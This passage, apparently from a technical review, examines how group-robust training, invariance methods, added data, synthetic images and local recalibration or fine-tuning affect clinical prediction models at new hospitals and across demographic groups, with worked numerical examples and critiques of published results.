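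The methods improved classification when the correlation in the training data was strong. The best models combined disentanglement with oversampling of the rarer combinations of disease and shortcut. They were more robust than models trained with rebalancing alone and took about as long to train. The comparison did not include group DRO, so it does not show whether group DRO would have done as well.

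There is a good reason to combine rebalancing with the penalty $D$. Suppose that 90% of patients with an effusion are men, 90% of those without one are women, and the two groups are the same size. Features that perfectly identify the disease then have a correlation of 0.8 with features that perfectly identify sex, so $D$ can fall to zero only if the network gets worse at predicting one of them. Rebalancing makes disease and sex independent in the training data, so the network can predict both accurately while $D$ falls to zero.

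Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the three measures, seems a poor choice for this purpose because it compares the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ and is zero when they are the same, even if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are dependent. If $z_2$ were an exact copy of $z_1$, the discrepancy would be zero although each set of features completely determined the other. Distance correlation, another of the measures, avoids this problem because it is zero only when the two sets are independent.

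### Groups defined by which tests doctors ordered

Patients also differ in which tests they have had: one may have a blood panel and a scan, another only the blood panel. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of tests as a group. The difficulty is that some groups have less informative records than others, so their lowest achievable losses differ even though no spurious correlation is involved.

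Konti and colleagues prove a simple version of this point. If two groups come from the same population and one has all the other's tests and some more, the group with more tests has a lowest achievable loss no higher than the other's, as long as the model can ignore the extra tests. They therefore minimise the worst group's excess loss, which is the regret from the previous section.

This requires an estimate of the lowest achievable loss in each group. The researchers obtain it by nested cross-validation:

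1. Set aside part of the group's training patients.
2. Use cross-validation on the rest to choose between several types of model, such as linear models and small networks.
3. Train the chosen type on the rest and measure its loss on the patients set aside.
4. Repeat until every patient has been set aside once, then average the losses.

The average $\hat R_g$ is uncertain, especially in a small group. If it is too high, it hides room for improvement. The researchers therefore subtract a margin $c_g$, which is half the width of a confidence interval, and use $\max\{\hat R_g - c_g, 0\}$ as the group's reference. An invented example shows the effect:

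| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cross-validated loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Reference | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Excess loss | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The groups have the same losses, but training now favours the small one. The margin shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of patients, so it works much like Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size. It also helps with another weakness of the estimate, which is that each reference comes from models trained on that group alone. Models might predict much better for a small group if they were also trained on data from the others.

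To let data from one group of patients improve predictions for another, the model by Konti and colleagues has a separate encoder for each combination of tests and a single final classifier for all patients. They prove that sharing the classifier is not enough, because each encoder can place its patients in a different region of the feature space, and a flexible classifier can treat those regions independently. They therefore add a penalty that draws patients with the same outcome towards a common point, whatever tests they had. With this penalty, two groups can improve each other's predictions even if they have no test in common.

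On three medical datasets, including tabular and image data, the method reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% and excess loss by up to 95% compared with earlier methods. It had an advantage when the groups differed in their lowest achievable loss, or when a group could not train a good model alone but benefited from the others. The comparison changes both the model and the objective, so the 79% reduction does not measure the effect of replacing loss with excess loss alone.

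Like ordinary group DRO, the method protects only against changes in group size. If a hospital starts ordering scans for milder cases, the model's predicted risks for scanned patients can be wrong, even if the model previously performed well in every group.

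## Whether robustness carries over to unseen hospitals

Group DRO protects only against mixtures of its training groups. If a new hospital's patients are such a mixture, the model's expected loss there cannot exceed its loss on the worst training group. Otherwise there is no guarantee, and a model can improve on its worst training group while getting worse at the new hospital.

For example, suppose that half of the X-rays at every hospital show a pneumothorax and that training can produce two models. One looks for the edge of the collapsed lung and is wrong for 20% of patients everywhere. The other looks for a chest drain. At hospital A, 90% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, as do 10% of the others. At hospital B, the shares are 85% and 15%. The new site is an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. The error rates are as follows:

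| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung-edge model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Drain model | 10% | 15% | 50% |

If the groups are the two training hospitals, group DRO selects the drain model, because its highest training error is 15%, compared with 20% for the other model. ERM would select the same model. At the emergency department, the drain model has an error of 50%, compared with 20% for the other model.

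Grouping patients by drain and diagnosis would prevent this. The drain model is wrong about everyone in two of those four groups, so group DRO would pick the lung-edge model if that model works equally well in all four. The emergency department's patients all belong to the two groups without a drain, so the department is a mixture of training groups, provided that X-rays within each group look the same as in training. A different scanner or milder disease could change how they look.

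One can extend the guarantee to hospitals that are close to a mixture. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the new hospital's distribution and the nearest mixture, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \max_g \text{error}_g + d.$$

The best possible classifier identifies which distribution a case came from with accuracy $(1+d)/2$ when both distributions supply equal numbers of cases. Networks can recognise a hospital from nearly every X-ray, and 99% accuracy means $d$ is at least 0.98, so the bound allows almost any error rate. A model can still do well at such a hospital if the differences don't affect the features it uses, but group DRO does not ensure this.

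### Fairness at other hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tests whether fairness achieved at one hospital lasts at others. It uses 3,456 models trained on the Boston images of MIMIC-CXR. The models cover every combination of four labels (no finding, effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training methods, with 12 settings and three runs for each. The methods are ERM, equal sampling, group DRO, two kinds of adversarial training that remove the attribute from the network's features, and averaging the network's parameters over the course of training.

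The external images came from CheXpert (Stanford), NIH and SIIM (both Bethesda), PadChest (Spain) and VinDr (Vietnam). The researchers defined the fairness gap as the difference between two demographic groups in how often a model missed disease.

On the Boston images, ERM's fairness gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. For cardiomegaly, the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was 20 points. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding" and 0.59 for sex in models predicting pneumothorax.

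Even in Boston, models predicting "no finding" that had smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlations between these two measures were −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores. Some conflict between equal error rates and calibration is unavoidable when a label is more common in one group than in another.

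Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC at the other hospitals, for every label and attribute. Fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax with sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

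A gap can open at a new hospital because the change affects one group more than another. If $\Delta$ is the rise in a group's error rate, the gap between women and men becomes

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + \Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}}.$$

One ERM model was trained at Stanford to predict "no finding". In the internal test, the share of ill patients it called healthy differed by only 0.1 points between women and men. On the Boston images, that share was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men. The gap between the sexes therefore grew to 3.2 points, although nothing in the internal test had suggested a problem.

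The researchers then looked for the best way to choose a model using only the Boston data. They discarded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model and compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute. The best rule was to pick the model whose features predicted the attribute least accurately, which led to smaller external gaps than picking the model with the smallest internal gap. When they chose each method's model by its internal gap, adversarial training had the smallest external gaps on average.

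This result is plausible. A model can have equal error rates in Boston because its use of age happens to offset some other difference between young and old patients, and that balance may not hold elsewhere. A model that barely encodes age depends less on that balance.

The published p-values overstate the evidence. The one for the comparison of the two rules is about 10⁻⁹³, but a rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a value that small. The researchers probably applied the test to their 1,000 bootstrap resamples, in which case the p-value depends on how many resamples they drew. They also set the cut-off separately for each dataset, so the external results may not apply to a hospital that keeps the original cut-off.

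### Methods that look for stable relationships

The adversarial training in that study removed patients' demographic information from the features. Other methods aim to improve prediction at new hospitals directly, by searching for relationships between features and disease that hold at every training hospital.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a set of features $\Phi$ for which the same classifier $w$ is the best one everywhere. With $R_e$ as the average loss at hospital $e$, it solves

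$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\,\circ\Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

In the example above, a drain multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by 9 at hospital A (0.90/0.10) and by 5.7 at hospital B (0.85/0.15). The best weight for the drain therefore differs between the hospitals, so IRM should reject it. If a visible lung edge occurs in 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 20% of the others at both hospitals, it multiplies the odds by 4 at each and meets IRM's requirement. But if both hospitals used drains in the same way, IRM could not distinguish the drain from a core feature.

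Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) minimises the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the variance of the losses across hospitals. If the losses are error rates, the drain model has an average of 0.125 and a variance of 0.000625, while the lung-edge model has an average of 0.20 and a variance of zero. This sum is therefore lower for the lung-edge model only if $\lambda$ is above 120. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on patients from A and B would choose a value below 120, because the drain model makes fewer errors on them.

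Feature alignment is meant to make the features have the same distribution at every hospital. Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises differences between hospitals in the features' means and covariances. Adversarial training can do the same job if it removes information about the hospital instead of information about demographics.

Aligning features across hospitals can remove information about the disease if its prevalence differs between them. If the features had exactly the same distribution at Mount Sinai and NIH, any classifier based on them would flag the same share of patients at both. Pneumonia's prevalence is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 percentage points.

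### Clinical tests against ERM

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ERM with seven such methods, including group DRO with regions or hospitals as the groups. They predicted death in intensive care with the eICU records, training on three American regions and testing on the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on the Boston and Stanford collections and tested on PadChest. The table gives test AUCs for five of the methods, with settings chosen on held-out patients from the training sites:

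| | Death, South | Eight X-ray labels, Spain | Pneumonia, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| ERM trained at the test site | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.841 |

The intensive-care comparison is uninformative because a model trained in the South did no better there than ERM trained elsewhere, so there was no loss of performance for the methods to prevent. The X-ray models did lose performance in Spain, but no method consistently beat ERM. CORAL did best on pneumonia, with a lead of 0.038 in AUC, but ERM's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.053 over five repeats. The X-ray models were also trained on only two hospitals, which gave the methods little chance to learn which relationships vary between hospitals.

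Zhang and colleagues then added artificial spurious features to the intensive-care records. One was a copy of the outcome with random errors for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. ERM's AUC fell from about 0.87 to 0.31. Group DRO reached 0.32 and the best method 0.40, so every method ranked patients worse than chance.

How the researchers chose the settings mattered more than which method they used. When they chose them using a separate set of hospitals where the artificial feature was uninformative, ERM reached 0.68 and IRM 0.73. In another experiment, they distorted patients' recorded weight so that it correlated with the outcome. Most methods, including ERM, did better when the strength of this correlation varied more between the training regions.

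In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed patients from the data so that men died more often than women in every training region but less often in the South. In the Midwest, for instance, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the women died, compared with 10% and 50% in the South. ERM had an AUC of 0.766 and group DRO 0.776. When the models also received the patient's sex as an input, the AUCs fell to 0.652 and 0.657. None of the methods made the model both fairer and more accurate overall.

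The mixture limit explains why group DRO, which used regions as its groups, helped so little. In every training region, at least 60% of the men and at most 15% of the women died. The same is true of any mixture of those regions, so no mixture resembles the South. The researchers had created the shift by changing the proportions of four groups defined by sex and outcome. Group DRO with those four groups might have protected against the shift, but the researchers did not test this.

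*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for dataset shift, allows a direct comparison between new hospitals and familiar groups. Its Camelyon17 task is to detect breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node slides from a hospital absent from training. CivilComments measures accuracy on the worst group of online comments, and all its groups occur in training. These were the accuracies, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

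| | Camelyon17, new hospital | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% (6.4) | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 70.0% (2.0) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 66.3% (2.1) |
| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 65.6% (1.3) |

Group DRO gained 14 points on groups seen in training but did not improve results at the new hospital. IRM and CORAL also seem to help on CivilComments, but the researchers attribute this to sampling the rare groups more often.

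ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and almost 23 points lower at the new one. The comparison uses different patients, so the new hospital's slides may simply be harder. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals and 85,054 external test patches from only 10 slides, so there are fewer independent cases than patches. The scores come from the standard image networks of the early 2020s, so they show how the methods compared then but don't measure how well current pathology models work.

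Hospitals also change over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, divided the intensive-care records of one Boston hospital into four periods between 2008 and 2019. An ERM model trained on the 2008–2010 data lost up to 0.090 AUC when predicting sepsis in 2017–2019. The researchers then trained models on the 2008–2016 data using group DRO, IRM, CORAL, adversarial training and a related alignment method, treating each period as a group. Some versions also used records from up to 1,500 patients in 2017–2019, without their outcomes.

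Compared with ERM trained on the same years, some of these models did significantly better and others significantly worse, but the differences were small. The table shows what this means for 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, of whom 11 develop sepsis, if doctors act on a predicted risk above 10%:

| Training | Missed cases of sepsis | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| ERM, 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
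| Adversarial, 2008–2016 and unlabelled recent patients | 3 | 28 |
| ERM, 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

More recent data made a larger difference than the choice of method. Across the study's four prediction tasks, extending ERM's training data to 2016 raised the AUC by up to 0.049.

Tuning is one reason the methods performed so much like ERM. Guo and colleagues report that it tended to select penalties too small to affect training much. The VREx example shows why this can happen when the validation patients resemble the training patients. But larger penalties did not help here either, so tuning cannot be the whole explanation.

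### Wider uncertainty sets

Another approach keeps the worst-case objective but protects against more than mixtures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lets each group's distribution change as well as its share:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_g q_g Q_g : W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g\Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

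The condition on $W_\infty$, a Wasserstein distance, means that one can turn $P_g$ into $Q_g$ without moving any case further than $\varepsilon_g$ or changing its label. The method measures this movement in the features that reach the network's last layer. At each training step, it moves a case's features by at most $\varepsilon_g$ in the direction that raises the loss, then applies group DRO to the result. Small groups get a larger $\varepsilon_g$ because their training cases represent the whole group less reliably.

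For a two-class model whose last layer has weights $w$, moving the features by $\varepsilon_g$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon_g\lVert w\rVert$. The model therefore has to classify each case correctly by a margin, which must be larger in small groups. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size, this requirement changes the gradient within each group.

The hierarchical method was tested on CelebA photographs in which the smallest group, blond men, wore no glasses in the training set but did in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% after this change. The hierarchical method's fell less, but it still dropped 18 points, from 90.4% to 72.1%.

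Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, also allow shifts within groups, but move the inputs themselves. For each training case $(x,y)$, they search for an altered case $(x',y')$ that maximises

$$\ell(y', f(x')) - \gamma\, c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. A larger $\gamma$ permits only smaller changes, which brings the method closer to ordinary group DRO. They predicted income from census data, with groups defined by race and income, and gave the training data a different mix of education levels from the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. The last two results varied by 4 and 6 points between runs, so the gain over group DRO is uncertain.

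Neither study used clinical data. Both uncertainty sets allow each case to move a limited distance, which could cover slight differences in positioning or exposure. A new scanner might change every image by much more than that, and raising the limit $\varepsilon$ would force training to account for many changes that never happen.

For health records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SurvMaximin*, use information about the new hospital to choose the set. Their method combines Cox survival models from several hospitals without sharing individual patients' records:

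1. Each source hospital $l$ fits its own model and shares the coefficients $b_l$, which measure how strongly each feature affects the risk of death.
2. The new hospital calculates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its patients' features. It does not need to know who died.
3. The method chooses the coefficients $\beta$ with the highest worst-case reward:

$$\max_\beta \min_l \big\{2\,b_l^\top \Sigma \beta - \beta^\top \Sigma \beta\big\}$$

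The reward is the variance in (transformed) survival time that $\beta$ would explain at the new hospital if $b_l$ were the true coefficients there. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives a reward of zero, so the best $\beta$ never has a negative worst-case reward. This $\beta$ is the weighted average of the source coefficients that is closest to zero, with distance measured by $\Sigma$.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated features with equal variance have coefficients of (1, 0.8) at one hospital and (1, −0.6) at another. The method gives coefficients of (1, 0), keeping the first feature, whose effect is the same at both hospitals, and dropping the second, whose effect changes direction.

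This set is wider than group DRO's in that the new hospital can have any mix of patients. But the relationship between features and outcome must still be a mixture of the relationships at the source hospitals. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) makes the same assumption for a new healthcare centre. If the true coefficients in the example were (−1, 0), the reward would be −3 (in units of the features' variance), and the hospital would do better without the model.

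Wang and colleagues tested SurvMaximin on patients admitted with Covid-19 to 15 healthcare centres in France, Germany and the United States. They treated each centre in turn as the new one and predicted death within 3, 7 and 14 days. The AUCs were comparable to those of models trained at the centre itself, and sometimes higher, even though SurvMaximin had not used the centre's outcomes. Its coefficients also varied less. For patients aged 18 to 25, they ranged from −1.43 to −0.7, compared with −6.58 to 0 for the locally trained models.

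This result is the most encouraging of these for new hospitals, but it does not show that the worst-case objective was responsible, because the real-data comparison did not include averaging the hospitals' models. The simulations did include a standard meta-analysis, which performed about as well when the hospitals were similar and worse when they differed a lot. Also, a Cox model's coefficients only rank patients by risk. Predicting their actual risk requires the new hospital's baseline death rate, and therefore some outcome data from that hospital.

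Later work extends the approach. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) applies it to nonlinear machine learning models, and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies it to classification. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (2024) first estimates how features and outcome are related in the new population, then protects against mixtures of that estimate and the sources. This should make the model less cautious if the estimate is good.

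### Larger pretrained models

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on a great deal of unlabelled data and then adapt to a particular task. If the pretraining data come from many kinds of patients and equipment, the network may learn core features that it would not learn from a single hospital's data.

There is some evidence of a benefit when one hospital's data change over time. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports this for models pretrained on electronic health records. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* draws the same conclusion in its survey of earlier research, but also cites a study that found pronounced drift across medical institutions. A hospital usually keeps much of the same equipment, coding and local practice from one year to the next, but all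 of these can differ at a new hospital.

Pretraining does not necessarily prevent a model from performing worse at unseen hospitals. The X-ray networks that Zhang and colleagues tested in Spain had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, but still performed much worse than a model trained there. Pretraining on medical images may produce better features, but such models also retain information about the scanner and institution, which a classifier fitted to one hospital's data can use as a shortcut.

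A larger model could do better at a new hospital without narrowing the gap between internal and external performance. If its internal AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and its external AUC from 0.75 to 0.80, patients at the new hospital would benefit, but the drop would still be 0.10. The results on change over time do not show whether larger-scale pretraining reduces the drop between hospitals. A fair test would adapt a small and a large pretrained model to the same data and compare how much performance each loses at a hospital that supplied none of the pretraining data.

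## Changing the data or updating the model locally

Robust objectives rarely make up for having no data from the hospital where a model will be used. Developers can instead add real or synthetic cases to the training data, or adjust a trained model to the hospital's own patients.

### When another hospital's data help

A hospital with few patients can borrow records from elsewhere. The larger sample reduces random error, but the other hospital's patients differ, which introduces a systematic one. Suppose that a hospital wants to estimate its death rate, which is really 8%, and can pool its patients with an equal number from a hospital where the rate is 10%. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points:

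| Patients from each hospital | Own patients only | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,500 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Pooling always pulls the estimate towards 9%. With 100 patients the reduction in random error is worth that price, and with 1,500 it isn't.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied the same trade-off in models predicting death in intensive care. They used data from 12 eICU hospitals, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Compton and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects on chest X-rays.

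To decide which hospitals to add, Shen and colleagues propose a simple rule:

1. Train a classifier to tell the candidate hospital's patients from one's own.
2. Average the probabilities it gives the candidate's patients of coming from the candidate. With equal numbers from each hospital, this score is about 0.5 if the hospitals are indistinguishable and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart.
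3. Add the hospitals with the lowest scores first.

The score correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital moved to another. It explains only about 9% of the variation in that change, but differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with that change. Including outcomes in the score made almost no difference, so a hospital can apply the rule before it has outcome data.

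At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals left it unchanged. These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, which at a typical death rate of 5–10% includes only 20 to 40 deaths. The effect of adding data also depends on the type of model. At hospital 443, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the least similar hospitals.

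The rule does not reliably protect the worst-served group. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason. The rule would also be hard to use with X-rays, because networks can identify the hospital from nearly every image, so all candidates would score close to 1.

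### What more cases can do that reweighting cannot

Reweighting changes how much each existing training case influences the model. Suppose that a training set includes 20 patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and that one in ten such patients has an unusual form of the condition. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 has it, in which case reweighting cannot train the model to recognise it. With 200 patients, that chance is less than one in a billion.

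Having ten times as many patients in a group also cuts the random error in the group's average loss to about a third, whereas counting each existing patient ten times leaves it unchanged.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) tested a version of group DRO with a penalty on unequal group weights, using CT scans from several centres. Its best F1 score was 0.835, with a penalty of 0.5, compared with 0.804 for class-weighted training. The result was sensitive to tuning, and a penalty of 0.3 gave only 0.726. Group DRO also cannot recover signal from a distribution that was never observed in training, according to the paper. Pfohl and colleagues suggested collecting more data when standard training performs poorly for a group.

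The new cases must not introduce a new shortcut. In the Canadian mammography study, adding abnormal cases but no normal ones from outside collections made the model worse.

### Artificial images

If real cases are unavailable, a developer can generate some. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. Their method has three steps:

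1. Train the diffusion model on labelled images, and on unlabelled ones where available, so that it can produce an image with a given diagnosis and attribute, such as a woman with fluid in the lungs.
2. Generate images with every value of the attribute equally common, while keeping the original prevalence of each diagnosis.
3. Train the diagnostic model on the real and artificial images together.

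They tested it on three kinds of images. The improvements are relative to a baseline trained on real images only:

| Images | Test site | Had the generator seen images from the test site? | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node slides (Camelyon17) | New hospital | No | Accuracy up 48.5% |
| Chest X-rays from Stanford | NIH | No | Average AUC up 5.2%, gap between the sexes down 44.6% |
| Skin photographs from the United States | Australia | Yes, without labels | Sensitivity for high-risk conditions up 63.5%, gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller |

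Most of the improvement in the first result came from colour augmentation, which varies the colours of the training images at random. Adding the artificial images improved accuracy by only 3.2% over colour augmentation alone, so colour augmentation by itself must have improved it by about 44%. This makes sense because the hospitals' slides differ mainly in their staining.

The skin result is the largest, but it comes from an extreme setting in which the training data had at most 100 images of the rarer sex. That sex was the more common one in the Australian test set. The generator was trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, so the test site was not unseen. Oversampling the rarer sex, the closest alternative to group DRO in the comparison, narrowed the gap only slightly.

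The chest X-ray result is the best evidence that artificial images can help at a new hospital, because the generator was not trained on any NIH images. However, the comparison did not include group DRO.

Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may draw the wrong disease for a rare group, or keep producing the same few variants, and that the diagnostic model will then make confident mistakes. A generator can also copy a shortcut: if nearly every pneumothorax in the training data comes with a drain, it will probably draw drains too, unless the developer has labelled them and asks for images without one. Ktena and colleagues say that artificial images should supplement the collection of real ones, and developers should test the resulting model on real images, ideally from other sites.

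### Distorting images to hide demographics

Augmentation can also try to remove a shortcut. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, distorted the Boston images of MIMIC-CXR by rotating them up to 90 degrees, shearing them, shrinking them to as little as 40% of their size and applying a fisheye effect. They hoped that this would make patients' race, age and sex harder to recognise while leaving signs of disease visible. The table shows how well a network could recognise an attribute, and how much the error rates of disease models differed between groups:

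| | AUC for recognising it, original | Distorted | Gap in error rate, original | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (Black patients) | 0.954 | 0.826 | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Age (over 80) | 0.899 | 0.818 | 20.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |

The AUCs in the first two rows are for one racial group and one age group, while the gaps cover all racial or age groups. The reductions in the gaps look larger as percentages (5%, 14% and 22%), but the confidence intervals for the gaps before and after overlap almost completely. For race, the interval was 1.0 to 10.0 points before and 0.7 to 9.7 points after.

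The results also fit the proposed explanation poorly. The gap between the sexes shrank most in relative terms, yet sex remained almost perfectly recognisable. The difference in AUC between age groups grew slightly, from 0.114 to 0.125, and the models' average AUC for disease fell from 0.744 to 0.724. Wang and colleagues also tested balancing, adversarial training and other remedies, and no method was consistently best. Distortion has a practical advantage in that it needs no demographic labels.

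### Recalibration and fine-tuning

The smallest local update is recalibration, which usually means fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to local outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{r^*}{1-r^*} = a + b\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is the original risk and $r^*$ the corrected one. The intercept $a$ raises or lowers all risks, and a slope $b$ below 1 makes them less extreme. The earlier prevalence correction is the special case where $b$ is 1. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* also lists isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve and so needs more data.

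Even updating the intercept requires a fair number of outcomes. With 50 deaths among 1,000 patients, uncertainty in the local death rate alone makes the corrected odds uncertain by about 30% either way.

Recalibration cannot correct a model that ranks patients badly, so the hospital must change the model itself. One way is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on local cases. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* describes models that predict infections after surgery. Updating them with local data significantly improved discrimination when they were transferred between two academic hospitals with similar infection rates, and performance then remained stable over time. According to the study, every site needs many records, careful data preparation and its own monitoring.

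How many cases fine-tuning requires depends on the task:

- A Dutch model that outlines lung tumours did less well in India. After fine-tuning on fewer than 100 Indian cases, it performed significantly better on new Indian patients and no differently on Dutch ones, according to *Comparing the performance of a deep learning-based lung gross tumour volume segmentation*. The developers stopped training early so that the model would not forget what it had learned.
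- *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) moved an ultrasound model to a cheap handheld probe. Fine-tuning on two images nearly doubled the rate of gross failures. With more images, the error fell by about 0.75 mm each time their number doubled.
- For smartphone photographs of X-rays, fine-tuning on a limited number of photographs did not recover the lost performance, as *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports.
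- *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* compared two language models for predicting readmission at a New York health system. With 1,000 local examples, the one pretrained on that system's own notes did better than one pretrained on Florida's, but its advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

Training only on local patients is a poor choice if outcomes are rare. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* compared models that predict death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure. Models trained on all centres' data did better than models trained at single centres, and so did federated models, which hospitals train together without exchanging patients' records. Hospitals can still recalibrate a shared model locally.

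### Local data compared with robust training

*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) allows a fairly direct comparison. It predicts readmission at eICU hospitals that supplied no training data, and includes an "oracle", which by convention is a model trained on data from the test hospitals:

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.513 |
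| Adversarial (DANN) | 0.543 |
| IRM | 0.583 |
| The paper's own method (UdonCare) | 0.621 |
| Oracle | 0.693 |

IRM closed 39% of the gap between standard training and the oracle, and the best method closed 60%. Local data therefore helped more than any of the objectives. However, the standard model was barely better than guessing, which left unusually large room for improvement. The comparison also omitted group DRO.

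In the Spanish X-ray test by Zhang and colleagues, too, a model trained on local images detected pneumonia far better than any of the robust methods.

In both studies, the local model had a full training set from the test site. Hospitals more often have to choose between a robust model and a standard model updated on a few hundred cases, and neither study compared those two.

Some studies fine-tuned models on cases from other hospitals instead of local cases. *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) adapted a medical image-and-text model to grade diabetic eye disease. Fine-tuning it with ERM on some collections improved results on others, and several methods designed for unseen sites did no better than this fine-tuning. By contrast, *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) found that such fine-tuning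 performed significantly worse than the method it proposes on every dataset, and argues that ERM on the training sites cannot guarantee robustness elsewhere.

### Tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners

Some researchers go further and argue that hospitals should build models locally from the start. In *The Case for Local AI Development*, Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) argue this for former gold miners in Southern Africa, many of whom have silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from silica dust that can look like tuberculosis on an X-ray. In earlier work on miners, the best commercial system had an AUC above 0.98 for telling diseased from normal lungs, but only 0.81 for detecting tuberculosis when some patients had silicosis or both diseases.

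The researchers used about 2,000 miners' X-rays and two international collections. They report three measurements:

- They mapped how a public, internationally trained model represents the images. International X-rays with and without tuberculosis formed separate clusters, while the miners' X-rays formed one cluster in which the two were mixed.
- Halving the image resolution lowered accuracy for silicosis by up to 5% but did not harm detection of tuberculosis.
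- They compared heat maps for three models on an international collection. The most accurate model, at 95.5%, focused on a letter "J" in the corner of the example image. Two others had accuracies of about 80%, and one of them focused on the actual nodule.

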